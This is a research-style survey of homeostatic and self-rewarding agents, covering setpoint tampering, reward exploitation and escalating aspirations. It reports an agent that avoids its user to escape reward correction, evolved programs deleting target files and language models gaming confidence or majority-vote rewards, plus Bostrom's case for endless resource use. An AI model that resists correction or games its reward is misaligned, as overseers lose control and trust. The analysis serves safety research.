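An agent that judges the future by today's setpoint blocks updates because it predicts that its later self will follow the new one. A designer can remove this incentive by having the agent plan as though all its future actions will still serve today's setpoint. The agent then has no incentive to provoke changes to the setpoint or tamper with it, because it scores every step of its plan by the same setpoint. It also has no incentive to block updates, because it doesn't expect them to lower its reward. If the setpoint does move, the agent makes a new plan.

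Everitt, Hutter and colleagues illustrate the difference with a grid containing rocks and diamonds. The designer wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The user corrects the reward function when the agent walks past, and the agent can also change it by stepping on certain tiles. A standard agent uses the tiles to make both objects rewarding and collects both. An agent that judges outcomes by its current reward function and foresees the correction avoids the user and gathers rocks. The agent that ignores changes to its reward function when planning doesn't avoid the user or use the tiles, so it walks past the user, is corrected, and gathers diamonds. But it has no reason to seek the user out, so in a different layout it might never be corrected.

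Ignoring reward changes also makes the agent careless about causing them. Everitt, Filan and colleagues prove that an agent that ignores the effect of self-modification is indifferent to it, and may therefore damage itself. Suppose two foods both restore an agent's energy to its setpoint, but one also raises the setpoint by 5 units. The agent has no preference between them, so it will always choose the one that raises the setpoint if that one is slightly easier to reach.

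The agent also cannot prepare for setpoint changes that it could easily predict. For example, a robot's target charge might rise from 50% to 80% every evening, after its solar charger has stopped working for the night. Because the robot plans using the daytime target, it stops charging at 50% and then spends the night at least 30 percentage points short. It can still learn to prepare for a disturbance, such as a cold night, because that affects its state and not its setpoint.

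The learning algorithm also matters. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) studies what agents learn when something else may override their chosen actions. Q-learning ignores the overrides because it updates its estimates as though the agent will take the best next action, while Sarsa accounts for them because it uses the action the agent actually takes. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues suggest that this difference may carry over to changes in the reward function. But Q-learning alone would not make an agent ignore its setpoint. If the setpoint is one of the agent's inputs and the reward reflects changes in the setpoint, the agent can learn to move it. To prevent this, the designer would also have to score every outcome by the current setpoint and hold that setpoint fixed in the agent's predictions.

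Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, offer a method that preserves some foresight. They call part of the world delicate if a reward for it is hard to specify and deliberately influencing it could easily do harm. Their agent scores each action as if the delicate part would develop the way it would under a default action. A robot trained this way could charge up for the evening, because its target would rise anyway, but it would gain no reward by changing the target. Beyond a single step, though, experiments alone cannot reveal the effects this calculation needs, so the designer has to supply a causal model. That is easier when the designer wrote the setpoint's update rule than when the setpoint depends on how people react.

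Another approach, which Everitt, Hutter and colleagues call direct learning, treats the intended reward function as fixed but unknown and the user's feedback as evidence about it. An agent that learned its setpoints this way would have no reason to change the true value, only to get better evidence of it. This could still be unpleasant for the user, because the agent might interrogate them to get that evidence. And if the agent misjudges how people's behaviour reflects their wishes, it may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

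Even an agent with no incentive to move its setpoint may move it by accident. Farquhar and colleagues say that removing the incentive is safe only if the delicate part of the world is stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. A running average without an anchor is not stable in this sense, since it drifts even in an agent that does no planning. Designing an agent to ignore its influence on the setpoint is therefore reasonable when the setpoint has a safe anchor, but it does not protect a setpoint that drifts.

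## Agents that exploited rewards computed from their own state

A homeostatic reward depends on the agent's internal state, an estimate of how an action will change that state, and a setpoint. Agents have exploited each of these. In Metoyer's grid puzzles, for example, the setpoints were fixed, but most agents stopped solving one of the puzzles once they had a free action that emptied all their needs.

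The experiments below show how quickly evolution or training can find a flaw in a reward computed from an agent's own state, and which repairs lasted. The theory of tampering incentives predicts that an agent will learn to move its own learned setpoint to lower its drive, but none of the experiments shows an artificial agent doing this. Most of the agents had no setpoint, so they are evidence only by analogy.

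### Energy that came from nowhere

PolyWorld is a simulated world built by Larry Yaeger, in which creatures controlled by small neural networks move around, eat, fight and mate. Every action uses energy, and a creature that runs out dies and becomes food for the others. Once a population can sustain itself, its evolution depends only on survival and reproduction, not on a score.

In early versions of Polyworld, parents gave none of their own energy to their offspring, but each newborn started with a good supply. Yaeger recalls in *Polyworld Movies* that for a while the only populations to evolve were "indolent cannibals", which stayed in one place, mated with and killed each other, and ate the dead. If a newborn starts with 10 free units of energy, parents that eat it can gain up to 10 units, and they can do the same with the next one (derived here).

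Yaeger then made each parent give its child a genetically set fraction of its own energy at birth. The child's energy now came entirely from its parents, so eating it could at best return what they had spent. Clusters and moving swarms still appeared, but the static cannibal populations did not come back.

Free energy was probably only part of the explanation, because similar colonies still evolved when Yaeger removed the food that dead creatures leave behind. The main advantage of staying together seems to have been that mates were always close by.

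PolyWorld's creatures had no setpoint, learned or fixed, and more energy was useful to them up to the limit of what they could store. But the repair works because every gain now has a matching loss, which is also why the ceiling on drive-reduction reward works.

### Food that tastes better than it is

Keramati and Gutkin suggest that an animal estimates a food's effect from its taste and smell, before digestion. Let K be the amount by which a food really changes the internal state, and K̂ the estimate. The reward is

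r = D(h) − D(h + K̂)

while the state itself changes by K.

An experiment with thirsty animals supports this. The animals first learned to press a green key for water. The experimenters then disconnected that key and added a yellow one. Animals that received water by mouth from the yellow key soon switched to it. Those that received the same amount directly into the stomach never switched, although the water would have relieved their thirst. In the model, water that an animal cannot taste has an estimated effect of zero, so it produces no reward.

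Saccharin, the calorie-free sweetener, produces the opposite error. Suppose an agent has 6 units of energy and a setpoint of 10, and expects a sweetened drink to add 5 units. Its drive is 4 before the drink and, by its estimate, 1 afterwards, so it earns 3. Its energy is still 6, so the next drink earns 3 as well, and so does every drink after that. In general,

total reward = D(start) − D(end) + the sum of (true drive after each step − estimated drive after it)

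The last term has no limit if the estimate stays wrong (both derived here).

Keramati and Gutkin note that animals can correct such estimates by learning what a food really provides. If the agent halves its estimate after each drink, it earns rewards of 3, 2.5, 1.25 and so on, for a total of 8 (derived here). The drink then loses its appeal. An estimate fixed by evolution would not improve this way.

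An agent that estimates calories correctly can still overeat if its reward includes Keramati and Gutkin's bonus for tasty food. When their simulated agent could choose between ordinary and tasty food with the same calories, it preferred the tasty food and again ended up above its setpoint.

People can also interrupt the link between eating and nutrition. Someone with bulimia, which has many causes, may vomit after a meal and so absorb less of it. According to a possibly apocryphal story, ancient Romans vomited at banquets to make room for more food. In these examples, the effect of a meal changes but the body's setpoint does not. The setpoint in Keramati and Gutkin's simulations is also fixed, so fixing a setpoint does not protect against a wrong estimate or an added bonus.

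### Programs that deleted their target

The clearest case of a system tampering with its target comes from software that evolves computer programs. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes an experiment that scored programs by the difference between their output and an ideal output stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, although they were broken. One of them had deleted the target files, so the scoring function had nothing to compare outputs against and gave every program a perfect score.

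In homeostatic terms, the score was a drive and the text files were the setpoint. People had written the files, so the setpoint was not learned, and the programs found out how to exploit the score through random variation, not planning. Still, deleting the files removed the gap between output and target without improving the output. The researchers could prevent this by changing the scoring function or forbidding programs to delete files.

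The same collection describes a case in which researchers let the mutation rate evolve, expecting better results, and evolution turned mutation off. Most mutations are harmful, so lineages with fewer of them did better in the short run, but they could no longer adapt. The problem disappeared when selection did not focus on short-term fitness. The case did not involve a setpoint, but an agent that can adjust how fast it learns its setpoint might make a similar mistake, for instance by shutting off learning because each update reduces its reward.

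### The noisy television

Curious agents compare their observations with a reference they learn themselves. A typical one trains a model to predict its next observation and receives the model's error as a reward. In an ordinary maze, the error shrinks as the agent gets to know each corridor, so the agent moves on to somewhere new.

A source of randomness removes this limit. If a television shows one of 30 channels at random whenever the agent presses a button, even a perfect model can give each channel only a probability of 1/30. The surprise, which is minus the logarithm of the probability, is then ln 30, or about 3.4. The agent receives that reward at every press for as long as it keeps pressing, whereas a corridor that starts out equally surprising and becomes half as surprising on each visit yields only 6.8 in total (derived here).

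In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues put a television like this in a 3D maze. Curious agents took much longer to learn to reach the goal, though some managed it with enough training. In *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018), Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues reduced the problem with an agent that stores earlier observations in memory and earns a bonus only for observations many steps away from those in memory. A new channel is one button press away, so switching to it earns little.

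The television resembles the setpoint that keeps moving away, so the agent always has another gap to close. In both cases the reward would run out if the reference stayed still or the agent could catch up with it. The learned prediction is not a setpoint, though, because the agent earns reward for being far from it.

### Surprise minimisation and the dark room

An agent can also earn reward for avoiding surprise. Keramati and Gutkin point out that drive can be read as surprise, with the setpoint as the least surprising state. This connects their theory to Karl Friston's free-energy theory, in which organisms act to keep surprise low.

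A well-known objection is that an organism that minimizes surprise should find a dark, quiet room and stay there, because nothing unexpected would happen. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) reply in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* that surprise depends on what a creature expects. An animal that expects to be fed would find starving very surprising, even in a quiet room.

This reply works if evolution fixes the animal's expectations, because the animal will then leave to look for food. But an agent can also learn its expectations by counting, as in the experiments of Sajid and colleagues. Suppose it starts with one count for being fed and one for starving. After eight steps of starving, it expects to starve with probability 9/10. Its surprise at starving has fallen from 0.69 to 0.11, and being fed would now surprise it more than starving does (derived here). In the same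 way, the agents that started next to a grey wall came to prefer it.

Another reply is that few environments stay quiet for long. *SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) rewarded agents for reaching states that were likely under a model of the states they had already visited. In Tetris, the agents learned to clear rows, because a board that fills up keeps producing unfamiliar patterns. The reference was learned, and the agents could account for their own influence on it, so the conditions for tampering were present. The result was useful because the blocks kept falling, and keeping the board familiar meant playing well. The same reward would favour sitting still in a room where nothing happens.

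### Language models trained on their own confidence

Developers often train language models to reason by rewarding correct answers, which requires an answer key. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, replaced the answer key with the model's own confidence. At each point in a response, a language model assigns a probability p to every token, or word fragment, in its vocabulary of |V| tokens. Their measure, self-certainty, is higher the further these probabilities are from all being equal:

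self-certainty = −(average of ln(|V| × p))

where the average runs over the whole vocabulary and every position in the response. With a vocabulary of just two tokens, a 50/50 split gives 0, a 90/10 split 0.51 and a 99/1 split 1.61. The measure has no upper limit, so a model can never be certain enough (derived here). The objective has no setpoint and is not satiable.

The model wrote seven solutions to each of 7,500 mathematics problems, and training raised the probability of the ones it was more confident in. The table gives the scores of Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, on two sets of mathematics problems and two coding tests.

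| Test | Before training | Trained on confidence | Trained on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 67.3% | 79.2% | 82.6% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 54.4% | 61.2% | 63.6% |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 9.3% | 15.3% | 8.5% |
| CRUXEval-O (coding) | 23.6% | 41.6% | 34.1% |

Rewarding the model for confidence improved its mathematics almost as much as rewarding it for matching the answer key. It improved coding more, although the training had not covered coding. This is plausible if the model tends to be more confident when it is right.

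Zhao and colleagues also compared two ways of measuring confidence. In the first, a frozen copy of the original model scored every response. Around the 100th update, the model in training learned to raise its score by adding a second, already solved problem to the end of its answer. Its responses became much longer and its accuracy collapsed. In the second, the model's current version did the scoring, and training stayed stable. Zhao and colleagues concluded that a scorer that evolves with the model prevents this kind of exploitation.

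In later work, the protection did not last. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, used the evolving scorer to train another small model, Qwen3-1.7B. Between steps 30 and 80, its self-certainty rose from 55.03 to 61.54 while its accuracy fell from 73.43% to zero. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, from a different model family, also ended at zero accuracy. In one example, a model late in training repeatedly listed and rechecked the divisors of 284 but left out 142, although it had calculated that 284/2 = 142. Its confidence was higher in this response than at its best checkpoint.

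So a fixed standard is not always harder to exploit than a moving one. The frozen scorer kept making the same mistakes, so the model could keep exploiting them. Neither scorer measured whether the answer was correct, so freezing the scorer did not help, just as anchoring a setpoint does not help when the anchor is at an unsafe value.

Lu and colleagues reduced the decline by making the reward harder to earn. They ranked the tokens of each response by certainty and compared responses to the same question in ten windows along the ranking. One response beat another if its certainty was higher in at least eight windows. A response received a reward of 1 if it beat at least three quarters of the others, and 0 otherwise. They did not train on responses that were too short to compare or on questions for which every response received the same reward.

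In one comparison, accuracy with the method of Lu and colleagues peaked at 73.4% and finished at 72.7%, whereas accuracy with plain confidence training fell from 69.7% to 62.7%. Simpler changes did much less to prevent a collapse. Capping the reward by giving 1 to the two most confident responses and 0 to the rest raised the peak on Qwen3-1.7B to 75.9%, but accuracy still ended at 6.1%. Discarding 40% of responses at random left the final accuracy at 15.1%. The method of Lu and colleagues still uses only confidence, and their tests cover small models and fairly short runs, so it may have delayed the decline without removing its cause.

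### Language models trained to agree with themselves

A model can also produce its own reference answers by voting. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each question 32 times and treated the most common answer as correct. Each response earned a reward of 1 if it matched that answer and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time, one particular wrong answer 35% of the time, and various others the rest of the time. With enough samples, the right answer wins the vote, and training pushes its share towards 100%. If the first two percentages are swapped, training pushes the wrong answer towards 100%, and the reward rises just as much (derived here). *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves in general that this reward drives a model towards whichever answer was already most likely. The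 method can therefore raise accuracy a good deal when the most common answer is usually right.

Shafayat and colleagues' model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, improved at first, and at its peak it had roughly doubled its score on three held-out mathematics tests. On two of the three training sets, it matched the peak of a model trained on correct answers. On the third, DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, it reached 75% of that model's final performance. Accuracy on DAPO peaked after about 400 to 600 steps of 16 problems each, around the middle of the first pass through the data (derived here), and then fell. On another set, the decline came after more than two passes.

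The reward jumped as accuracy collapsed. The model had begun to produce nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. Shafayat and colleagues explain that a model which always gives the same answer earns the maximum reward because its answers always match. Learning to repeat one answer can be easier than learning mathematics.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model answering science questions after 846 training steps. Asked how much sucrose to dissolve in water, the model correctly calculated 68.4 g but gave 0 as its final answer. On an unrelated question, it derived the correct maximum speed of a wheel and again answered 0. Every sample agreed on 0, so both answers earned full reward even though the model could still solve the problems.

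Unlike self-certainty, this objective can be fully satisfied, because no response can earn more than 1. The collapse shows that an agent may still end up in a bad state when it satisfies its objective.

Among these cases, the voted answer is one of the closest to a learned setpoint. It is the target for each response, and the model's own behaviour determines it, as an agent's past states determine a setpoint based on a running average. However, each response is only one of 32 votes, so it rarely changes the target it is scored against. The model can therefore slide into uniform answers without learning to manipulate the vote. This looks more like drift than deliberate tampering (derived here).

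Shafayat and colleagues did include a weak penalty in training for moving away from the original model. They subtracted 0.001 times a measure of the difference between the two models' outputs from the reward. At that weight, a gain of 0.5 in reward outweighs the penalty for any difference below 500 units (derived here). The difference rose sharply just as accuracy collapsed, so the penalty was evidently too weak to prevent the collapse. Zhao and colleagues used a similar penalty and found that setting its strength meant trading stability against performance.

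Another approach, used in *Co-rewarding* (2025), makes agreement harder to fake by also training on rephrased versions of the questions. On three models, the accuracy of the voted answers dropped sharply under ordinary majority voting but stayed stable with the rephrased questions. This should help when a wrong answer depends on the wording of a question. It would not by itself prevent a model from answering 0 to everything, because rephrasing a question would not change that answer (derived here).

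Researchers still disagree about how far such training can go. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) concludes that rewards based on a model's own confidence or agreement only strengthen its existing preferences, and that every method it tested eventually collapsed, whatever the settings. It still recommends these rewards for brief training on the problems a model currently faces. Lu and colleagues report gains that lasted through 80 steps of this kind of training. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) says it is still unsettled when training without answer keys works, and that some reported gains may come from spurious rewards or from test questions that leaked into the training data.

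Stopping training early is the most dependable remedy so far. Shafayat and colleagues recommend testing the model during training on a small set of questions with known answers and keeping the version that scores best. The model's own reward can't be used to choose that version, because it keeps rising after accuracy has started to fall.

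## Setpoints that rise with success

A setpoint that follows the agent's past states drifts in whatever direction disturbances push it. If the setpoint is instead always slightly above whatever the agent has achieved, it rises with each success, so the agent can reach one target after another without ever having enough.

### Standards that follow attainment

Economists have studied standards of this kind, which they call aspiration levels, since the 1950s. Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, gives the example of someone selling a house. Each day the seller sets a minimum price and accepts the best offer above it. If there is no such offer, the seller keeps the house and sets a new price the next day. Simon suggests that, over a series of choices, the aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. The fall ensures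 that the seller eventually finds an acceptable offer.

An aspiration level, like a setpoint, defines what is enough, but it is one-sided. A seller welcomes an offer above the minimum price, whereas energy above a setpoint counts as a deviation.

In aspiration adaptation theory, which Reinhard Selten developed with Sauermann, a decision maker has several goals, such as profit and market share, with no common scale for comparing them. *Reaching Good Decisions without Utility and Probability Judgements* (Selten, 2011) describes how the decision maker first tries to raise the target for the most urgent goal by one step. If that is infeasible, they try the next most urgent goal. If the current targets are already out of reach, they lower one target at a time until the combination is feasible. They stop when no target can feasibly be raised further, even if they needed much less.

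Selten and his colleagues tested this on people running a simulated monopoly for 50 periods and on others running a financial institution. Participants chose their own goals and targets, and in the monopoly task a computer showed them what was feasible. They mostly behaved as the theory predicts, raising exactly one target when improvement was possible and lowering exactly one when the targets were infeasible.

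The hedonic treadmill is the similar idea that a better standard of living makes people happier for a while, but they soon get used to it and the effect fades (Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan, 2022, *The pursuit of happiness*). Blain and Rutledge had 75 people choose repeatedly between two cars to win points and concluded, in the words of their title, that *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*.

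Suppose satisfaction is the amount by which income exceeds a standard, and the standard moves 1% of the way towards current income each month. A raise of 2 units creates a surplus of 2, which halves in 69 months. To hold the surplus at 2, income has to keep rising by 0.02 units every month (derived here). So an agent rewarded for exceeding its standard has a reason to keep raising its income, even if the standard only follows that income.

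### The escalation condition

A homeostatic agent gets no reward for exceeding its setpoint, so it climbs only if the setpoint moves ahead of it. Take the two equations of the drift model, leave out the disturbances, and let the setpoint aim for the current state plus a margin m:

h' = h + k(s − h)

s' = s + α(h + m − s)

(All calculations in this part are derived here.) The margin adds αm to the gap at each step:

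s' − h' = (1 − α − k)(s − h) + αm

The gap settles at αm/(α + k). The agent closes a fraction k of it at each step, so the state rises by

kαm/(α + k)

per step, and the setpoint rises just as fast. With k = 0.5, α = 0.01 and m = 1, that is 0.0098 per step, or about 98 units in 10,000 steps. Growth never ends as long as all three constants are positive and nothing else limits the state.

If the margin is a percentage of the current level, the setpoint grows exponentially. With a margin of 10% and a state that keeps up, the setpoint rises by 0.1% per step. It doubles about every 693 steps and is roughly 22,000 times its starting value after 10,000 steps.

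With the fixed margin, the drive stays at only about 0.02. If a designer froze the setpoint at any moment, the agent would close this small gap and stop. Because the setpoint instead rises as the agent succeeds, the agent is never satisfied.

A limit on total reward does not stop the agent from climbing. If the reward includes the effect of the setpoint's movement, an agent that starts at its setpoint collects a total of −0.02 over the 10,000 steps, while its state rises by 98 units. It would do worse if it stayed where it was, because the setpoint would settle 1 unit above its state, leaving a drive of 1 instead of 0.02. If the reward is calculated using the setpoint at the time the agent acts, the agent earns 0.0098 at every step for as long as it climbs.

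A designer can also create a margin by accident if the setpoint moves further after successes than after failures. Simon thought upward and downward adjustments probably differ in size. Suppose the state lands 1 unit above or 1 unit below the setpoint equally often, and the setpoint moves 2% of the way towards it after a success but only 1% after a failure. The setpoint then rises by an average of 0.005 units per step.

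### Why a restless agent can learn faster

Since endless dissatisfaction seems like a defect, it is natural to ask why evolution or a designer would favour it. Dubey and colleagues looked for an answer by giving reinforcement-learning agents a reward with three components:

reward = w₁ × r + w₂ × (r − Q) + w₃ × (r − ρ)

Here r is the reward from the task itself, Q is the agent's current estimate of the value of the action it took, and ρ is its aspiration level. The weights range from 0 to 1. The second component compares the outcome with what the agent expected, and the third compares it with the aspiration level. Dubey and colleagues treat the total as a crude measure of the agent's happiness.

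They tried 1,330 combinations of weights, along with many aspiration levels, and kept whichever collected the most task reward. An outer search like this can also choose setpoints. The agent updates Q from experience but does not learn ρ, which the designer fixes for the agent's whole life in most of the experiments and changes on a preset schedule in the others. The simulations therefore show the effects of a high or rising standard, but not whether an agent would learn one.

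The first agents moved around a 7 × 7 grid with walls, poison, traps that were hard to leave, and one square of food worth 1 point per visit. The table gives the average task reward for the best agent of each type over 100 such grids.

| Environment | Task reward only | Expectation only | Aspiration only | Expectation and aspiration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can stay at the food | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
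| Each visit to the food sends the agent to a random square | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| The food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

The aspiration level helps because it lowers the value of empty squares the agent has already visited. An agent that aspires to 0.95 and finds nothing on a square records a disappointment of −0.95. Unvisited squares still have a value of zero, so the agent heads for those. An agent with only the task reward values every empty square at zero, visited or not, so it wanders until it finds the food by chance.

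In these tasks, a fixed aspiration level does not change which policy is best, because it lowers the return of every policy by the same amount, w₃ρ/(1 − γ). Its entire benefit comes from its effect on how the agent learns. The expectation component does change the goal. Once the estimates settle, it has the same effect as reducing the discount factor from γ to γ/(1 + w₂), so a weight of 1 turns 0.99 into 0.495 (both derived here). This short-sightedness is useful when the food moves, because an agent that values the old location less abandons it sooner. In a small example by Dubey and colleagues, the value of the food square settles at 100 with the task reward alone, 5 with the aspiration component and 1.04 with both added components.

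### Aspirations that are too high, too low or pointless

The agent with an aspiration level was unhappy at first, while it was still finding empty squares, and became happier once it had learned a good route. Across the experiments, the agents that collected the most task reward tended to be moderately unhappy. Agents with very low aspirations were content but failed at the task. For example, an agent with an aspiration level of −0.1 is pleased with an empty square and will probably never find the food.

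Very high aspirations made every square look bad, so agents explored poorly. On a larger 13 × 13 grid, where food is harder to find, even the best fixed aspiration level caused problems. In a simplified version of this grid, each visit to the food returned the agent to its starting area. The agent fell short of its aspiration level there so often that it began to avoid the food. From the square next to the food, its learned route took three steps instead of one.

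Lowering the aspiration level by 10% halfway through life raised the average score on this grid from 132 to 145. Dubey and colleagues say this also beat combining the aspiration level with expectations, but they report the same figures for both, so the comparison is unclear.

They then studied changing aspirations in a simpler task, in which an agent chooses among ten slot machines 5,000 times.

| Slot machines | Task reward only | Fixed aspiration | Changing aspiration |
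|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly different average payoffs | 4,384 | 4,649 | 4,796 |
| Nearly equal average payoffs | 4,792 | 4,786 | 4,791 |
| Payoffs reshuffled halfway through | 4,191 | 4,561 | 4,559 |
| Payoffs that drift constantly | 32,220 | 30,880 | 34,609 |

When the machines were nearly equal, aspirations made the agents less happy and did not improve their choices. Dubey and colleagues compare this with the "paradox of choice", in which people with many similar options are dissatisfied with all of them.

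With constantly drifting payoffs, the best schedule started the aspiration level at 1.5 and raised it by 0.005 at every step. The level reaches 26.5 by the end of the agent's life, when the best machine's average payoff is about 11 (derived here). The agent collected more task reward than any other and grew steadily less satisfied. Its aspiration level rose on schedule whether it succeeded or not, so the escalation formula did not cause the rise. But the result shows that a search for good performance can select a standard the agent will never meet.

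Evolution may have done something similar, since it selects for reproduction rather than contentment. Dubey and colleagues also cite economic work that gives a different reason for relative standards to evolve. In that work, a creature that has a limited range of happiness and cannot distinguish nearly equal outcomes does better when its happiness depends on comparisons.

A designer can make an agent explore without making it dissatisfied. A standard exploration method that gives a bonus to rarely tried machines scored 4,876 in the first slot-machine task, more than any agent with an aspiration level. It fell behind those agents when the payoffs were reshuffled, a change it was not designed for. The case for setpoints that rise with success is therefore strongest for simple learners in changing environments.

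### When aspirations converge

Aspirations that follow success do not always escalate. In *Case-Based Optimization*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1996) studied a decision maker who repeatedly chooses from a finite set of options with random payoffs. The decision maker adds up how far each option's past payoffs were above or below the current aspiration level, then picks the option with the highest total. An untried option counts as zero, so the decision maker tries something new only when every familiar option has a negative total.

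In Gilboa and Schmeidler's model, the aspiration level moves part of the way towards the best average payoff so far in most periods, but occasionally jumps to a fixed margin above that average. They prove that if the jumps never stop but become increasingly rare, the decision maker ends up choosing a best option almost all the time, whatever the initial aspiration level.

The proof needs both parts of the rule. Without the jumps, the decision maker may settle for a mediocre option forever. If the aspiration level didn't adjust towards actual payoffs, a high level would stay high and make all the options look almost equally bad. For example, if two options always pay 10 and 8 and the aspiration level stays at 20, the decision maker picks the better one only about 55% of the time, compared with 75% at an aspiration level of 11 (derived here).

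The aspiration level stays bounded because the best option has a fixed average payoff. Making the jumps rare would not be enough to bound it. If the setpoint in the escalation model rose by its margin only at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, it would still gain about 1 unit in the first 10,000 steps and 10 in the first million, and it would keep rising without limit (derived here). Gilboa and Schmeidler note that with infinitely many unrelated options and a high aspiration level, the search for something better never ends.

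They expected a similar result to hold for continuous choices such as prices, where experience with one option gives information about its neighbours. Guerdjikova (2008) showed that it generally does not. With one class of similarity functions, the decision maker ends up choosing only the extremes of the range. She restored the result by changing both the similarity function and the adjustment rule.

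In games, the payoff table limits aspirations in the same way, but they may still settle at any of several levels. Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray (1994), in *Aspirations, Adaptive Learning and Cooperation in Repeated Games*, required each player's aspiration level to equal the long-run average payoff it produces. Almost any outcome can satisfy this, because players who aspire to exactly what they already get have no reason to change. Similarly, an unanchored setpoint fits equally well at any level. In the games, adding small random disturbances to the players' strategies rules out many of these outcomes.

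In *Evolving aspirations and cooperation*, Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998) let players' aspirations change during a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They proved that if aspirations change slowly and random disturbances are rare, both players eventually cooperate most of the time, even though each would earn more in any single round by defecting. To see why cooperation survives the disturbances, suppose both players aspire to roughly the payoff from cooperating. If one defects, the other falls short of their aspiration and becomes more likely to defect too. Once both defect, both fall short, and they drift back to cooperation.

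Convergence does not guarantee good choices. *Naive Reinforcement Learning with Endogenous Aspirations* (2000) found that letting aspirations follow payoffs can stop a learner from being dissatisfied with even its best strategy, but also makes it spread its choices across strategies instead of keeping to the one with the highest average payoff.

### What stops the climb

A target that a designer fixes, such as the expected gain given to the agents in *Aspiration-Based Q-Learning*, cannot escalate. A setpoint that runs ahead of attainment needs a brake. The table applies several brakes to the escalation model, with the same constants as before and a starting level of 10. (All calculations in this part are derived here.)

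| Brake | Margin of 1 unit | Margin of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| State cannot exceed 50 | Stops at 50, with a drive of 1 | Stops at 50, with a drive of 5 |
| Setpoint cannot exceed 50 | Stops at 50, with no drive | Stops at 50, with no drive |
| Agent loses 1% of its state per step | Stops at 50, with a drive of 1 | Doubles about every 900 steps |
| Anchor at 10, with strength 0.001 | Stops at 20, with no drive | Rises by about 0.01 per step |

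In the first row, if the setpoint gets too far ahead of the state, it falls after failure until it is one margin above what the agent can achieve. It never falls further, so the agent stays at its physical limit and keeps trying to exceed it. A ceiling on the setpoint is better because the agent can reach it and rest there.

Losses that rise with the level stop the climb only if they rise fast enough. A loss of 1% per step eventually offsets the effort that a fixed margin produces, but a percentage margin produces effort that grows as fast as the loss. If the loss grew with the square of the level, at 0.001h² per step, the climb would stop at 50 for the 10% margin too. Diminishing returns have a similar effect in economic growth. *Status, Intertemporal Choice, and Risk-Taking* (Ray and Robson, 2012) models people who care about how their consumption compares with others', which could drive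 endless competition. Ray and Robson prove that if each extra unit of investment produces less than the one before, the economy must converge to a unique steady state, although people in that state keep taking risks.

The anchor in the last row has to pull the setpoint down more strongly than the percentage margin pushes it up. At a strength of 0.001, the two effects grow at the same rate, so the setpoint keeps rising. A strength of 0.002 would stop it at 20.

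Whether a setpoint falls after failure also depends on how the agent responds. Simon pointed out that someone who cannot find a satisfactory option may widen the search instead of lowering the standard, and that more persistent people rely more on searching. A persistent agent therefore tries harder before it lowers its target.

Failure may also come too late to be a useful signal. In Selten's financial experiment, participants knew that a severe crisis was very likely at some point, but they could not learn from quiet periods how bad it would be. Those who set their investments directly took more and more risk as quiet periods passed. Those who had to set explicit goals, such as the highest default rates they wanted to be able to survive, increased their risk much less. An agent that raises its setpoint after every success is in the same position as the first group if its failures are rare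 and severe. For example, a delivery robot that raises its target speed after each trip without a collision will not lower it until it has a collision.

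## Unlimited effort under a bounded objective

An agent whose setpoint keeps rising never reaches it. But an agent can also work endlessly towards a fixed setpoint, because it can always do a little more to make sure that it has reached the setpoint and will stay there.

### The case for an agent that rests

Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher who designs tests of homeostatic behaviour for AI systems, argues that an agent with several homeostatic goals is safer than one that maximises a single quantity. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that each goal has a best range, and too much is as harmful as too little, so the agent has less to gain from extreme actions.

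Suppose a workshop robot has to keep ten spare parts on a shelf, its battery at 80% and the room at 20 °C. It works on whichever is furthest from its target. Once all three are at their targets, making more parts or more heat would only do harm, so the robot waits until someone takes a part or the battery runs down.

Having several goals also discourages the agent from sacrificing one for another, provided that large deviations are penalized disproportionately. With squared drives, being 3 units short on each of two goals gives a total penalty of 9 + 9 = 18, while being 6 units short on one and 0 on the other gives 36 (derived here).

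### Making sure

The standard objection comes from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of one chapter, explains that an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips can always try to become more certain that there are ten. The agent values that added certainty more than stopping, so even a modest goal could lead it to divert most resources into infrastructure.

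Homeostatic agents are open to the same objection. (All calculations in this part are derived here.) If the internal state fluctuates, then

average squared drive = (average gap)² + variance of the state

A room that averages exactly 20 °C with a standard deviation of 1 °C still has an average squared drive of 1. Insulation that cuts the standard deviation to 0.1 °C would lower the average squared drive to 0.01. So an agent that is at its setpoint on average still gains by shielding itself from disturbances, which may include people.

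A simple example shows what decides whether the agent stops adding safeguards. Suppose meeting the target is worth 1 and missing it is worth 0. The agent starts with a 50% chance of missing it, and each safeguard, such as another sensor or a spare part, divides that chance by ten.

| Safeguards | Chance of missing the target | Gain from the latest safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
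| 2 | 0.005 | 0.045 |
| 3 | 0.0005 | 0.0045 |
| 6 | 0.0000005 | 0.0000045 |
| 7 | 0.00000005 | 0.00000045 |

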